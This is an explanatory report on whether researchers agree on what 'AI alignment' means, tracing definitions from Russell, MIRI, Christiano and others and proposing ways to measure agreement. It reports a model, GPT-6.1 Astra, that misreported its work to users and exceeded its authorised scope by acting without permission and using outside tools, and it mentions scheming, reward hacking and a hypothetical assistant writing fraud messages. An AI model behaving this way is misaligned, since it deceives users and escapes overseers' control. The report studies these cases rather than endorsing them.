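# Is academia settling on one definition of AI alignment?

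## Where the rival definitions of alignment came from

AI alignment is the problem of making artificial intelligence systems act as people intend, or as people would be right to want, and also the field that studies this problem. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, gives the usual short definition, that AI systems should follow human intentions or values. Almost anyone can accept this because it leaves the details open. Intentions and values are different things, and "human" could mean the user, the company that built the system or everyone alive. Whether academics now agree on a definition depends on how they fill in those details, and they began to fill them in differently almost as soon as the term existed.

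The word "alignment" has an older technical sense in language processing. Aligning a text with its translation means matching each word with the word or words that translate it. The dispute is not about this sense.

Alignment in the newer sense is a relation between two things. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position: 'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, start from this point and conclude that anyone who speaks of AI alignment must say what has to be aligned and what it has to match. The object of alignment is the thing that has to be aligned, which may be a model's outputs, its goals, or a deployed system together with its users and institutions. The target is what the object must match, which may be instructions, intentions, preferences, interests, values or good outcomes. The principal is the person or group whose intentions or values count. The word comes from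 economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent whose aims may differ from the principal's. LaCroix builds a definition of alignment on this framework. The link between alignment and the economic framework is older than the present field. Shapiro and Schachter (2002), in *User-agent value alignment*, treated a user as the principal and a technological artefact as the agent, and worked out conditions under which the user could trust the artefact.

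### Russell, MIRI and the choice of a word

In November 2014, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, wrote about the problem on Edge, a website that publishes essays by scientists. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford reproduced part of the text on its own site. A human designer writes a decision-making machine's utility function, the formula it uses to rank possible outcomes, and Russell worried that this function may not be "perfectly aligned with the values of the human race". A more skilled machine makes the problem worse. In slides for a talk, Russell explains that if the designer leaves out some element of human values, the policy that ranks best under the machine's utility function often pushes that element to an extreme.

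In a second piece for Edge, in 2015, Russell called for "intelligence that is provably aligned with human values". He wanted to change the aim of AI research as a whole. The field had followed statistics and economics in taking the utility function as given from outside, so a machine that turned the reachable universe into paper clips would count as an excellent decision-maker that had been given a bad goal. Russell thought nobody would accept that excuse from a person. He suggested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants by watching what they do. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning learns that coffee matters to the owner, without coming to want coffee itself.

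Russell wanted AI to be aligned with humanity's values, but people who borrowed his phrase did not always keep that part. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, reports that AI researchers, when pressed on what "value-aligned" meant, typically answered "the user's values". In a passage from his 2019 book, which appears in Noema's *Human-Compatible AI*, Russell explains that he had meant "value" in the economist's sense, as a measure of how desirable anything is, and that "human preferences" would cause less confusion. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) quotes a sentence from the same book about machines with objectives "imperfectly aligned with our own", which does not specify who "we" are.

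The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded, had worked for years on a similar problem under the name "Friendly AI". On 23 December 2014 it released a research agenda with the new word in its title, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (MIRI, *Our new technical research agenda overview*, 2014). In it, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) call a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". They divide the work into three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues whatever goals its makers give it, specifying beneficial goals, and making sure the agent helps its programmers correct it, since the first version will contain mistakes. Matching the machine to human values belongs mainly to the second challenge, and they thought the first had the most questions that researchers could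 already make progress on.

Arbital, a website of explanatory articles for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the material on AI, went further. Its undated page *AI alignment*, which is older than 2018, defines the topic as how to develop advanced machine intelligence such that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world", with the warning that "good" is a placeholder for a debate still in progress. This is outcome alignment, the definition on which an AI is aligned if running it leads to good results. The word "alignment" draws on the image of a rocket, which somebody has to point in a direction once it exists. The term was meant to name an entire field. "Control problem" suggested a struggle with a machine already pointed the wrong way, and "AI safety" suggested an extra to add after the engineering. Safety should instead be part of the engineering, as it is for bridges. The same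 page uses "value alignment problem", a phrase credited to Russell, only for the primary subproblem of matching an AI's preferences to human ones.

By the time the word was established, Russell used it for a machine's goals and MIRI used it for the results of running the machine. The fullest explanation of the split comes from Rob Bensinger of MIRI, though it is one participant's recollection, written years later and partly after a conversation with Yudkowsky. By his account, Russell and MIRI were both looking in 2014 for a replacement for "Friendly AI", and both disliked "the control problem", the name that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had used in his book *Superintelligence*. Russell proposed "alignment" in conversation, MIRI liked it, and both began using it publicly. Bensinger recalls that it only gradually became clear that they had understood "Friendly AI" differently and had each kept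 their old meaning for the new word. Russell meant a machine with good goals that defers to human beings, while MIRI meant good results from powerful AI by whatever technical means would work, including limits on what the system can do and "boxing", which means sealing it off from the outside world. In the discussion thread *When was the term AI alignment coined*, Bensinger adds that MIRI deliberately dropped "value" from "value alignment" because it did not want readers to think that learning values was the whole problem.

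The dates fit this account but don't prove it. Bensinger reports that drafts of the MIRI agenda used "Friendly AI" on 23 October 2014 and "aligned AI" by 20 November, the month of Russell's essay. But another contributor to the thread asked Russell about it at a public event, and Russell replied that he had not coined the name. Soares skimmed Bensinger's longer account and said that it did not quite match his own memory. Perhaps nobody coined the term in any strict sense, since MIRI's staff had written of systems "reliably aligned with the intentions of its programmers" before the change of name, although with a different target and a different principal.

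MIRI's usage also changed over eighteen months, from alignment with humanity's interests to alignment with those of the people running the system. Its second agenda, by Taylor and colleagues (2016), dealt with machine-learning systems and covered both better ways to specify an objective and ways to avoid large side effects when the objective is "imperfectly aligned". By then, Bensinger recalls, "aligned" was shorthand at the institute for "aligned with the interests of the operators".

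Jha and colleagues date the noun phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, in writing by Yudkowsky, Taylor's group and the researcher Paul Christiano, and find that academic and industry authors took it up in the following years. A commenter known as davidad gives a more detailed chronology in the thread *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*. Christiano's blog, originally called "AI Control", had been renamed "AI Alignment" by 2018. Rohin Shah's newsletter adopted the term in April 2018, and an online forum for the field took it as its name that July. Wikipedia's editors switched to it in April 2020, six months before Brian Christian's popular book *The Alignment Problem* came out. Davidad concludes that nearly every current use descends at least partly from MIRI. His evidence is a sequence of events, and even if he is right about the word, later writers may not have kept MIRI's meaning.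 According to the survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023), writers were often using "alignment", "AI alignment" and "value alignment" interchangeably, the confusion that MIRI had chosen its name to prevent.

### From the operator's wishes to the user's intent

In April 2018 Christiano, then at OpenAI, published a deliberately narrower definition. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) calls an AI, A, aligned with an operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition, called intent alignment, covers the system's motives but not its knowledge or skill. Suppose H prefers oranges, but A sincerely believes that H likes apples and buys apples. A is still aligned, because it was trying to do what H wanted and was only wrong about what that was. More knowledge of H would make A a better assistant but not a more aligned one.

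Christiano wanted to separate one problem he considered urgent, getting an AI to try to do the right thing, from the problem of finding out which thing is right, which he expected to need quite different techniques. His definition of "alignment" therefore leaves out some large worries, such as whether a well-meaning AI might distort its operator's values while trying to serve them. He called the definition "extremely imprecise". It is unclear what "trying" means for a machine-learning system. The system's motive need not match the objective for which its designers optimised it, just as evolution optimised human beings for reproduction but few people have that as their motive. He thought "what H wants", where H is the operator, was even harder to define.

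Christiano had not always used the word this way. He earlier described the "alignment problem" as how to build systems that share human preferences or values. His undated funding note, *AI alignment topics*, defines AI alignment as building systems that "robustly advance human interests". By December 2021, on the podcast AXRP, he was offering "intent alignment" as the more specific name. Even a careful author has used the word in three senses, so it is not very surprising that its meaning varies across the literature.

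In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues at DeepMind set out a research programme whose key question, as quoted in Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), was how to create "agents that behave in accordance with the user's intentions". They wanted to train agents for tasks in which nobody can write down a correct reward, by learning the reward from the user's feedback. The wording looks close to Christiano's, but "behave" defines alignment by what the agent does, so an agent that means well and blunders is not aligned. It also specifies that the intentions are the user's, whereas Christiano's "operator" could equally be a company.

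Iason Gabriel, a philosopher who also worked at DeepMind, compared that question with older statements about desires and values and pointed out that these are different targets. He examined six of them, mostly for the simple case of one person and one agent. Instructions fail because a machine may take them literally. King Midas got exactly the golden touch he had asked for, and in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, an agent rewarded for its score circled to collect points and never finished the race. Following expressed intentions avoids this problem, and Gabriel thinks researchers are right to work hard on it, but a person can intend something foolish or wicked. A machine can observe revealed preferences, meaning the preferences a person's behaviour shows. But many different reward functions fit the same behaviour, and behaviour is a poor guide to what people prefer in emergencies, which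 are rare. Behaviour also reflects addiction, spite, and low expectations in people who have had little.

Informed preferences are what people would want if they were rational and knew the facts. They remove mistakes but not malice, since, as Hume held, full information is compatible with any goal. Interests, or what is objectively good for a person, rule out self-harm and make harm to others less likely. But theft may be in the thief's interest, and when people's interests conflict, interests alone do not determine whose should give way.

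The remaining target is values, where the agent does "what it morally ought to do" by the standards of a person or a whole society. Gabriel favours this target partly because a moral principle can accommodate several of the other targets. Mill's harm principle, for example, lets people act as they like unless they harm someone else. To address the problem of who picks the principles, he proposes looking for fair ones that people of different beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than for the true moral theory. He also argues against the idea that engineers can solve the technical problem now and add the values later. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by maximising a numerical reward, probably suits moral theories that maximise something and may handle rights poorly, so the choice of method already favours some values.

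OpenAI's InstructGPT paper of 2022 applied the word "alignment" to a commercial language model. Long Ouyang and colleagues wanted a system that predicts text to do what its customers ask, so they fine-tuned it on human feedback. In a passage quoted by Jha and colleagues, Ouyang and colleagues observe that large language models produce untruthful, toxic or unhelpful text, and infer that "these models are not aligned with their users". Alignment here means that the model's output, which a person can read and rate, matches what users intend. Jha and colleagues call this "Alignment as Fine-Tuning" and note that the model may be following the developer's wishes as much as the user's. Soares and Fallenstein had reserved the word for machines more intelligent than any human being, but eight years later it covered a chatbot that gives a poor answer.

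| Definition | Object: what is aligned | Target: to what | Principal: for whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2014–15 | The machine's utility function | Human values | Humanity |
| Arbital, before 2018 | An advanced AI, judged by the results of running it | Good outcomes | Left open |
| Christiano, 2018 | The system's motives | What the operator wants | The operator |
| Leike and colleagues, 2018 | The agent's behaviour | Intentions | The user |
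| Gabriel, 2020 | The agent's conduct | Moral values | An individual or a society |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | A language model's outputs | Intent | Users, and in practice developers |

### One harmful request

Suppose a man asks an AI assistant to write messages that will talk an elderly neighbour out of her savings. The assistant understands what he wants and writes effective messages, and she loses the money.

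The assistant is aligned under Leike's definition because it behaved as its user intended. It is also aligned with the man under Christiano's definition, but "operator" could also mean the company that runs the service. If H is that company, and the company forbids fraud, then an assistant that knowingly helps the man is misaligned with H. The InstructGPT definition is ambiguous here because the messages match the user's intent, but Ouyang and colleagues list untruthful text among the signs that a model is not aligned with its users, and these messages are all lies.

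Gabriel foresaw this case, and gives the possibility of a harmful or unethical intention as a reason to limit the role of intentions. On Gabriel's list, the assistant is aligned with the man's instructions and expressed intentions, and arguably with his interests if he never gets caught, but not with values. By Russell's definition it is also misaligned, if "human values" means those of the human race. But his slides also mention machines whose goals are "aligned with those of a nefarious subgroup", which uses the word for a good fit with a bad principal. Arbital's definition concerns far more advanced systems, but if it is stretched to cover this assistant, the harm to the robbed neighbour is enough to make the assistant misaligned.

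Some of the definitions that still agree would lead to different verdicts if the messages were so clumsy that the neighbour laughed and threw them away. Christiano's verdict would stay the same, because the assistant tried just as hard. Leike's would change, because the behaviour would no longer achieve what the user intended. There would be little to object to under an outcome test, because nothing bad would have happened. For Russell, the fault was in the machine's objective, so it would remain.

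Russell and Gabriel differ on another kind of request, one that most people's conduct would support but a sound moral principle would forbid. Russell's robot learns what people value mainly from what they do. Gabriel argues that a machine cannot become ethical this way alone, because the people it learns from may be wrong.

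## What would count as a consensus, and how to test for one

Russell and Gabriel both want AI to be aligned with human values, but they would judge some machines differently. Whether they agree about alignment depends on how much of their views must match. Academics could agree at four levels: on the word, on a short definition, on the details, and on judgments about particular cases.

People agree on the word if they all call the problem "alignment" rather than "control" or "Friendly AI". They agree on a gloss if they accept the same short, general statement of what the word means, such as the usual one about human intentions or values. They agree on the details only if they name the same object, target and principal. They agree on verdicts only if they give the same answer when asked whether a particular AI system is aligned.

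Searching a database of papers can show how widely the word "alignment" is used, but that is weak evidence of consensus, because MIRI and OpenAI used the word for different problems. Agreement on a short definition is only slightly better evidence. Someone who wants an AI to obey its user and someone who wants it to refuse the user's immoral requests can both accept a definition that refers to "intentions or values", each with a different half of the phrase in mind. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a structured review of the literature, similarly reports that researchers share a high-level understanding of value alignment, but that their definitions are diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing.

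People who disagree on the details can still reach the same verdict. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the phrase "incompletely theorized agreement" for, among other things, judges who reach the same decision for different reasons. Conversely, two researchers can use the same definition containing the word "user" and judge a system differently because they have different users in mind.

### Concept and conception

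When people agree on a short definition but dispute the details, philosophers usually say that they share a concept but hold different conceptions of it. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), H. L. A. Hart observed that the idea of justice has a constant part, the precept "treat like cases alike", and a varying part, the criterion for deciding which cases are alike. Two people can accept the precept and still never agree on whether a rich man and a poor man should pay the same tax. John Rawls credited Hart when he distinguished the concept of justice from conceptions of it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). For Rawls, people with rival views share the concept because they all think institutions should draw no arbitrary distinctions between persons and should strike a proper balance between competing claims. A conception of justice is a set of principles for deciding which distinctions are arbitrary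 and which balance is proper.

In these terms, the common gloss is roughly the concept of alignment, and Christiano's and Gabriel's definitions are conceptions of it. A single paper can contain both. For example, LaCroix reports the common gloss and then offers a more specific account, on which misalignment arises whenever an AI system's objectives are mis-specified or the human principal and the artificial agent have different information. Someone could accept the gloss but reject this account.

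Jha and colleagues doubt that the rival ideas of alignment have even this much unity. They describe three ideals in the machine-learning literature, which concern carrying out tasks reliably, effects on society and preventing a takeover by AI. They argue that some interventions serve one ideal and damage another. For example, making a chatbot state fewer falsehoods reduces misinformation, but researchers who fear a takeover may object that it also makes the system more competent, and so better at scheming if its goals are bad. Jha and colleagues compare the ideals to "red all over" and "green all over", since nothing can be both, and conclude that no single ideal unifies them.

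This is a good argument against a shared conception but a weaker one against a shared concept, because rival conceptions of justice also conflict in practice. A utilitarian may recommend a tax that Rawls's principles forbid, but the two sides are still arguing about justice.

A better test of whether people share a concept is how they respond when they discover that they use the word differently. Translators who align sentences have no dispute with people who align AI systems, and if sharing the word caused confusion, the two groups could use different words. This is polysemy, where one word has several related meanings. If researchers would insist that their opponents had misunderstood what alignment is, they probably share a concept and disagree about how to define it. Such a dispute may settle in time, though W. B. Gallie argued in 1956 that some never do.

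### Counting agreement among six definitions

The simplest measure of agreement takes every possible pair of definitions and asks how many pairs match. Suppose someone sorts the six founding definitions by target. Christiano, Leike and the InstructGPT paper name what somebody wants or intends, Russell and Gabriel name values, and Arbital names good outcomes. Six definitions make fifteen pairs. The group of three contains three matching pairs, the group of two contains one and Arbital's definition matches nothing, so 4 pairs of 15 agree, or 27%. In general, if there are n definitions and nₖ of them fall in category k, the share of agreeing pairs is

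P = Σ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / n(n − 1)

which here gives (3×2 + 2×1 + 1×0) / (6×5) = 8/30.

The measured agreement among these six texts depends heavily on the categories. Someone who thinks that wanting and intending are different would put Christiano in a category of his own, and agreement would fall to 2 pairs of 15, or 13%. Someone who groups intentions, wants and values as "what humans want or value" would get 10 of 15, or 67%. If they also count a good outcome as one that humans want or value, Arbital joins the group and agreement reaches 15 of 15, or 100%. This broadest category restates the gloss, so the 100% measures agreement on the gloss rather than on the one detail that the 27% measures.

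Fewer pairs agree when the other details are added. For Russell and Christiano, the object is a machine's goals or motives, while for Leike, Gabriel and InstructGPT it is what the machine does or produces. Arbital is again alone. So 4 of the 15 pairs match on object, the same number as on target, but only Leike and InstructGPT match on both. They also both name the user as principal, at least on paper, so 1 pair of 15 agrees on all the details.

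These figures are an illustration, not a finding about the field. The six definitions were chosen because they started different usages, so low agreement among them is expected. A real study would draw its definitions from a specified body of papers, and it would need to show that its categories do not depend on who applies them. Researchers usually test this by having several people, called coders, sort the texts independently and comparing their labels.

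Raw agreement between coders is misleading, since people who labelled texts at random would sometimes match. With three equally likely categories they would match a third of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, corrects for this:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the share of comparisons in which the coders disagree. Dₑ is the share expected if all their labels were randomly shuffled. Alpha is 1 when the coders agree perfectly and around 0 when they do no better than chance. Suppose two coders sort the six definitions and differ only over Arbital, which one of them files under values because "good" is a value word. They agree on five of the six texts, or 83%, so Dₒ is 0.167. Dₑ is 0.621, which makes alpha 1 − 0.167/0.621, or about 0.73. Krippendorff usually advises relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.80 and drawing only tentative conclusions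 between 0.667 and 0.80, so disagreeing on one text puts this example in the tentative range.

Putting every definition in one broad category does not produce a high alpha. With only one category, coders cannot disagree, so expected disagreement is zero and alpha is undefined. Even a high alpha would not mean that the field agrees, because coders can agree perfectly that six authors mean six different things.

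Jha and colleagues give a related reason for their own lack of numbers. They anticipate the objection that claims about competing ideals need support from surveys, keywords or citation counts, and reply that researchers must first understand the disagreements conceptually to tell whether a method captures them. The calculations above partly support this reply, since the choice of categories moved the result from 13% to 100%. But counting cannot wait indefinitely, because a conceptual analysis cannot show how many people hold each view.

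### When a consensus is emerging

A high score at one date would show that a consensus exists. To show that one is emerging, researchers have to repeat the measurement at several dates and find that the score rises. The categories and the kind of paper sampled must stay the same, because changing either can raise the score by itself.

The six founding definitions show how easily a small sample can suggest a trend. The three earliest are Russell's, Arbital's and Christiano's, based on a copy of Arbital's page that dates it to March 2015, with an update in January 2017. No two of these agree on the target. Among the three latest, from Leike, Gabriel and InstructGPT, only Leike's and InstructGPT's name the same target. That one match, out of three possible pairs, accounts for the entire increase in agreement from 0% to 33%.

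In larger samples, the score can rise without anyone changing their mind, for example if thousands of new authors start working on chatbots and nearly all use the InstructGPT sense. That might still count as consensus, since fields often change as newcomers outnumber established researchers. A study could distinguish this from one camp persuading another by following the same authors over time.

Copying can also produce agreement. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) studied two other disputed terms with a method that would suit alignment well. They searched three databases for papers since 2012 in which a word such as "definition" or "taxonomy" appeared within four words of "AI model", "AI system" or a synonym. They kept 37 studies from 896 records. They also read more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents by hand, and recorded each definition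 word for word with its source and date. They compared what kind of thing a model or system is under each definition, which features each definition mentions, and how each relates models to systems. Then they traced where the definitions had come from.

Most of the definitions in regulations and standards came from a few sources, chiefly documents from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, and the textbook that Russell wrote with Peter Norvig. This made definitions somewhat more consistent across countries, but it also spread the ambiguities of the originals. Anyone counting matching sentences would have found a strong consensus, but regulators still could not tell where a model ends and a system begins. In a similar study of alignment, forty papers that repeat one sentence of Gabriel's should not count as forty independent judgements, although they would show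 that his wording had become standard.

### Two cases

Agreement on verdicts is the hardest level of agreement to fake, because people have to make a vague definition specific before they can apply it to a case. Suppose the owner of a video site asks for a recommender system (software that picks what each visitor sees next) that gets as many clicks as possible. The system does this, and visitors stay for hours longer than they meant to. Many become angrier and sleep badly.

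Jha and colleagues use a recommender of this kind to separate two of their ideals. Under Task Reliability, an AI is aligned if it does what its developers want, so the recommender may well succeed. Under Social Judiciousness, an AI is misaligned if its outputs, in the setting where people use it, create or worsen undesirable trends in society, so the recommender fails. Task Reliability concerns the software's measurable behaviour, while Social Judiciousness concerns the software together with the people around it, so two experts could accept every fact about the site and still disagree about whether the recommender is aligned.

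The founding definitions divide similarly, although some were written with quite different machines in mind. The recommender is aligned under Christiano's definition if the owner counts as the operator, and under Leike's and InstructGPT's if the owner also counts as the user. It is misaligned under Russell's because its objective omits things people value, such as sleep. It is also misaligned for Gabriel, who warned that behaviour can reflect addiction, and under Arbital's outcome test. With the definitions split three to three, 6 of the 15 possible pairs agree, or 40%. But "user" could just as well mean the visitors, who did not intend to stay up all night. The recommender would then be misaligned under Leike's and InstructGPT's definitions too, and agreement would rise to 10 of 15 pairs.

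The owner can also change the verdict afterwards. Once newspapers report the harm, the owner may say that nobody ever intended to keep people awake, and a system that was judged to follow its owner's intentions is then judged to have violated them. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that people can easily reconstruct intentions in retrospect, and recommends judging a system against a target fixed beforehand. The paper also objects that a test by consequences leaves the time horizon unclear, since the recommender might look harmless after a week but not after five years.

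The other case is real. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, gives the reasons from an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The model was worse than its predecessor in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had and had not done, which the report calls deception. It also had trouble with what OpenAI calls "scope authorization": it continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

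Mint describes alignment as how well a model adheres to "what humans would like it to do", while Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a summary of the same story, refers to tests of whether a system "follows human intent". Readers would hardly notice the difference, because both descriptions lead to the same verdict on these facts. OpenAI itself treats scope as part of alignment. Its safety overview of the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, lists staying within authorised scope as one of the ways that model was better aligned than an earlier one.

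| Definition | Click-maximising recommender | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Russell | Misaligned | Probably misaligned, if the behaviour reflects its objective |
| Arbital | Misaligned | Open, since it depends on the results of running it |
| Christiano | Aligned with the owner | Open, since it depends on what the model was trying to do |
| Leike and colleagues | Aligned if the owner is the user, misaligned if the visitors are | Misaligned |
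| Gabriel | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| InstructGPT | Aligned if the owner is the user, misaligned if the visitors are | Misaligned |

Four of the six definitions suggest that GPT-6.1 Astra is misaligned, each for a different reason. The model did not behave as its users intended (Leike), gave them untruthful output (InstructGPT), and did what a person of ordinary morals would think wrong (Gabriel). For Russell, the behaviour is only evidence, though fairly good evidence, that the model's objective leaves out something people care about, such as being asked first.

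Christiano's definition is harder to apply. The model was still aligned if it believed its user preferred finished work to a string of questions, like the assistant who bought apples by mistake, but it was misaligned if it knew the limits and ignored them. The false reports make an honest misunderstanding less likely, but a model can also misdescribe its work by mistake, and a test that records only behaviour does not show which happened.

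An outcome test is also hard to apply here because OpenAI never released the model and neither news report describes any harm from these tests. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* observes that recent working definitions from OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, count deceptive or unauthorised behaviour as misalignment whether or not it leads to harm. Under an outcome-based definition, that behaviour matters only for what it would lead to. But Arbital's page also gives a looser one-line version, which is to build systems "such that running them is a good idea". People can judge that in advance, and OpenAI evidently decided that releasing this model was not a good idea.

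Even those who call the model misaligned might disagree about how to measure misalignment. Jain told the Journal that staying within scope trades off against avoiding laziness, and that GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. A user who asks for a finished piece of work intends the model to finish it and to respect some limits, often unstated. Turning "follows human intent" into a test score means deciding how much each counts. Turning an abstract concept into something measurable is called operationalisation, and two laboratories could accept the same definition but operationalise it differently.

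People can also agree about such a case without using the disputed word. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company held back the earlier model because it fell short at "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work. Someone who rejects every definition in the table could accept that explanation.

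### What reviews, textbooks and networks can show

Reviews of definitions give the most direct evidence about glosses and details, because they collect what authors wrote. A good review can show which targets appear and how often, and if it records dates, readers can look for a trend. But it covers only authors who define the term, and others may leave it undefined either because they consider the matter settled or because they never thought about it. Its results also depend on the reviewers' categories, as the count of six definitions did, so a review with one coder and no measure of reliability deserves less trust.

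Textbooks show what newcomers learn and what their authors think they can state without an argument. Comparing successive editions takes little work and shows how these change over time. But a textbook is the work of a few people, often appears years after the research it describes, and may simplify a dispute that its authors know well. The history that Sun and colleagues traced suggests that textbooks can also create the agreement they seem to record.

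Network data, on who cites whom and who writes with whom, comes with dates and covers thousands of papers, including those that give no definition. It can show whether the people who use the word "alignment" form one community or several, but not what they mean by it. Two groups may share a definition without reading each other, and rivals may cite each other often in order to disagree. Jha and colleagues raise this objection to a 2025 study by Roytburg and Miller, which found that papers on AI ethics and on AI safety mostly cite their own side. They accept that this is evidence of insular communities, but say it cannot establish whether the two sides' ideals conflict.

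None of these methods tests verdicts directly. That would require giving the same cases to a broad sample of researchers, stating whether the principal is the site's owner or its visitors, and repeating the survey some years later.

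## What reviews find when they compare definitions

Four recent reviews are relevant to whether researchers define alignment the same way. Each covers a different part of the literature and addresses a slightly different question, such as what authors want an AI system to do or what they mean by "values". The reviews provide good evidence that much of this literature is vague, but weaker evidence that its authors disagree.

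### Broad agreement and shallow definitions

The closest thing to a direct comparison is *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, which Jack McKinlay and three colleagues published in its final form in March 2026. They wanted to work out what computer scientists mean by "value alignment" and suggest a more precise definition. In November 2023 they searched the academic database Scopus for English-language computer science papers on value alignment, human preferences and a few related topics such as virtue ethics. They narrowed the 734 results to 128 by reading titles and abstracts and then skimming the full texts. They added 44 papers from the bibliographies, for a total of 172.

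One person then coded the papers, labelling each relevant passage by topic and creating the labels while reading. The coder read the abstract, introduction and conclusion of all 172 papers, and the full text of 85, which were mostly about building aligned systems rather than about governance or the moral status of machines. The labels fell into six broad themes, including the challenges of value alignment and the design of value-aligned systems.

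McKinlay and colleagues found broad agreement at a high level, but the more detailed definitions were varied, shallow or missing. Some authors define value alignment as coordinating objective functions, so that the quantity a machine maximises matches what a person wants. Others state a broad goal and give little idea of how to reach it. Another group asks whether norms, meaning social rules such as "do not drop litter", promote the values people hold. This group wants to align rules, which none of the six founding definitions sets out to do.

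McKinlay and colleagues also found that authors use "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably for what an AI should match, and they suggest distinguishing them. Values are the most general. Goals are what someone's values lead them to pursue in a particular situation, and preferences are how they rank the options. A woman who values her health may have the goal of running twice a week and a preference for the morning. Her preference alone would not show an AI why she runs. But even careful authors find it hard to keep to such distinctions. The abstract of McKinlay and colleagues' review describes value alignment as matching AI behaviour to people's "desires", while its introduction refers to their values.

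The claim of broad agreement is the team's judgement after reading the papers, and they give no number for it. Since only one person did the coding, nobody can calculate how often a second reader would have chosen the same labels. The review also can't show how many papers lack a definition, because at the full-text stage McKinlay and colleagues kept a paper only if it both attempted to define value alignment and discussed the difficulty of getting people and machines to act in aligned ways. They don't seem to have applied this rule strictly, since one of the papers they criticise for having no definition also appears among the studies they report finding in the survey.

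This entry rule probably also increased agreement. The team removed papers that used "values" in a sense unrelated to ethics or society, then those that did not treat alignment as a problem between people and autonomous machines. The remaining papers were bound to share a rough idea of the subject.

Scopus also leaves out most workshops and many computer science conferences, and McKinlay and colleagues excluded the online forums where much of the discussion of alignment happens. Russell's, Arbital's and Christiano's definitions all appeared first on websites, so a search like this would find them only through papers that cite them. The search ended just as papers about aligning large language models began to multiply. McKinlay and colleagues think the newer work fits their analysis, but they recommend repeating the review for papers published after 2023.

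### A summary of the field or one more definition?

McKinlay and colleagues end their review with their own definition, which they word differently in the abstract, discussion and conclusion. The abstract describes value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents that aims to express abstract values and put them into practice in different contexts. This process has to deal with each side's limited understanding and different groups' conflicting demands. The discussion describes it as identifying, operationalising and calibrating values, where calibrating means checking whether a system still fits people's values and correcting it if not. In the conclusion, value alignment is about letting people and machines interact in ways that support several competing and changing values.

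This seems a fair list of what researchers in the area work on, but a less convincing account of what they mean by the term. McKinlay and colleagues report that the research they analysed neglected calibration, and that the typical study aligns just two agents, at least one of which usually follows a fixed policy. If so, few of the 172 papers can have used the term to mean an ongoing process of mutual correction, and the definition describes what McKinlay and colleagues think the field ought to study.

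The process definition also makes alignment an activity, whereas the founding definitions make it a condition that a system is either in or not in. If the owner of the click-maximising video site starts asking visitors every month what they value and adjusts the recommender each time, the owner is doing value alignment as McKinlay and colleagues define it. But for the first few months the recommender may still keep people up half the night. Someone who asks whether it is aligned yet needs the older sense of the word, which McKinlay and colleagues also use when they warn that systems will become misaligned without calibration. Their definition therefore competes with the older ones, although it could complement them as an account of how to reach and maintain the condition that the older definitions describe.

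McKinlay and colleagues make a stronger case that vague definitions do practical harm. Researchers in this area usually test their methods on simulations they invented themselves, and the review found no reliable set of common test cases. It suggests this is partly because authors who are unsure what value alignment is can't tell whether another team's test suits their own interpretation. In one such test, the "public civility game", an agent has to learn to throw a bag of rubbish towards a bin rather than into another agent's path. Hardly anyone would defend throwing it into the other agent's path, so the test does not show how the method would handle a real conflict of values.

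### What papers about language models leave unclear

*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) examines how language processing researchers specify what they are aligning, using papers from the ACL Anthology, the main archive for computational linguistics. It uses "sociotechnical alignment" for work on whether an AI system's behaviour is socially desirable, as opposed to whether a training method works well.

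Dönmez and Falenska started with 37,260 entries from 2022 to early August 2025, of which 34,135 had an abstract in English. They kept 1,089 papers that matched at least two of seven keywords: alignment, value, moral, feedback, reinforcement, preferences and sociotechnical. They then used software to group the papers by topic and removed groups on subjects such as medicine and code generation, which left 790. Three master's students read the titles and abstracts of these and judged 497 to be about alignment. Excluding 206 purely technical papers and ten that involved images or other media left a corpus of 281.

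Dönmez and Falenska had students label 50 papers independently and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. On whether a paper was about alignment at all, kappa averaged only 0.55 across the three pairs of students. After the students discussed their disagreements and labelled another 50 papers, it rose to 0.80. The improvement suggests that people can learn to apply the category consistently.

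The students also labelled each paper by the behaviour its researchers wanted from the system, such as being safe or unbiased. Dönmez and Falenska call this behaviour the "alignment target". They use "normative concept" for what the behaviour has to match, which is what "target" has meant so far in this report. For example, researchers might want a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests (the behaviour) because most people in some country consider such help wrong (the normative concept). The desired behaviours were distributed as follows, with some papers receiving more than one label.

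| Desired behaviour | Labels | Share of the 281 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified | 69 | 25% |
| Safety | 62 | 22% |
| Cultural | 33 | 12% |
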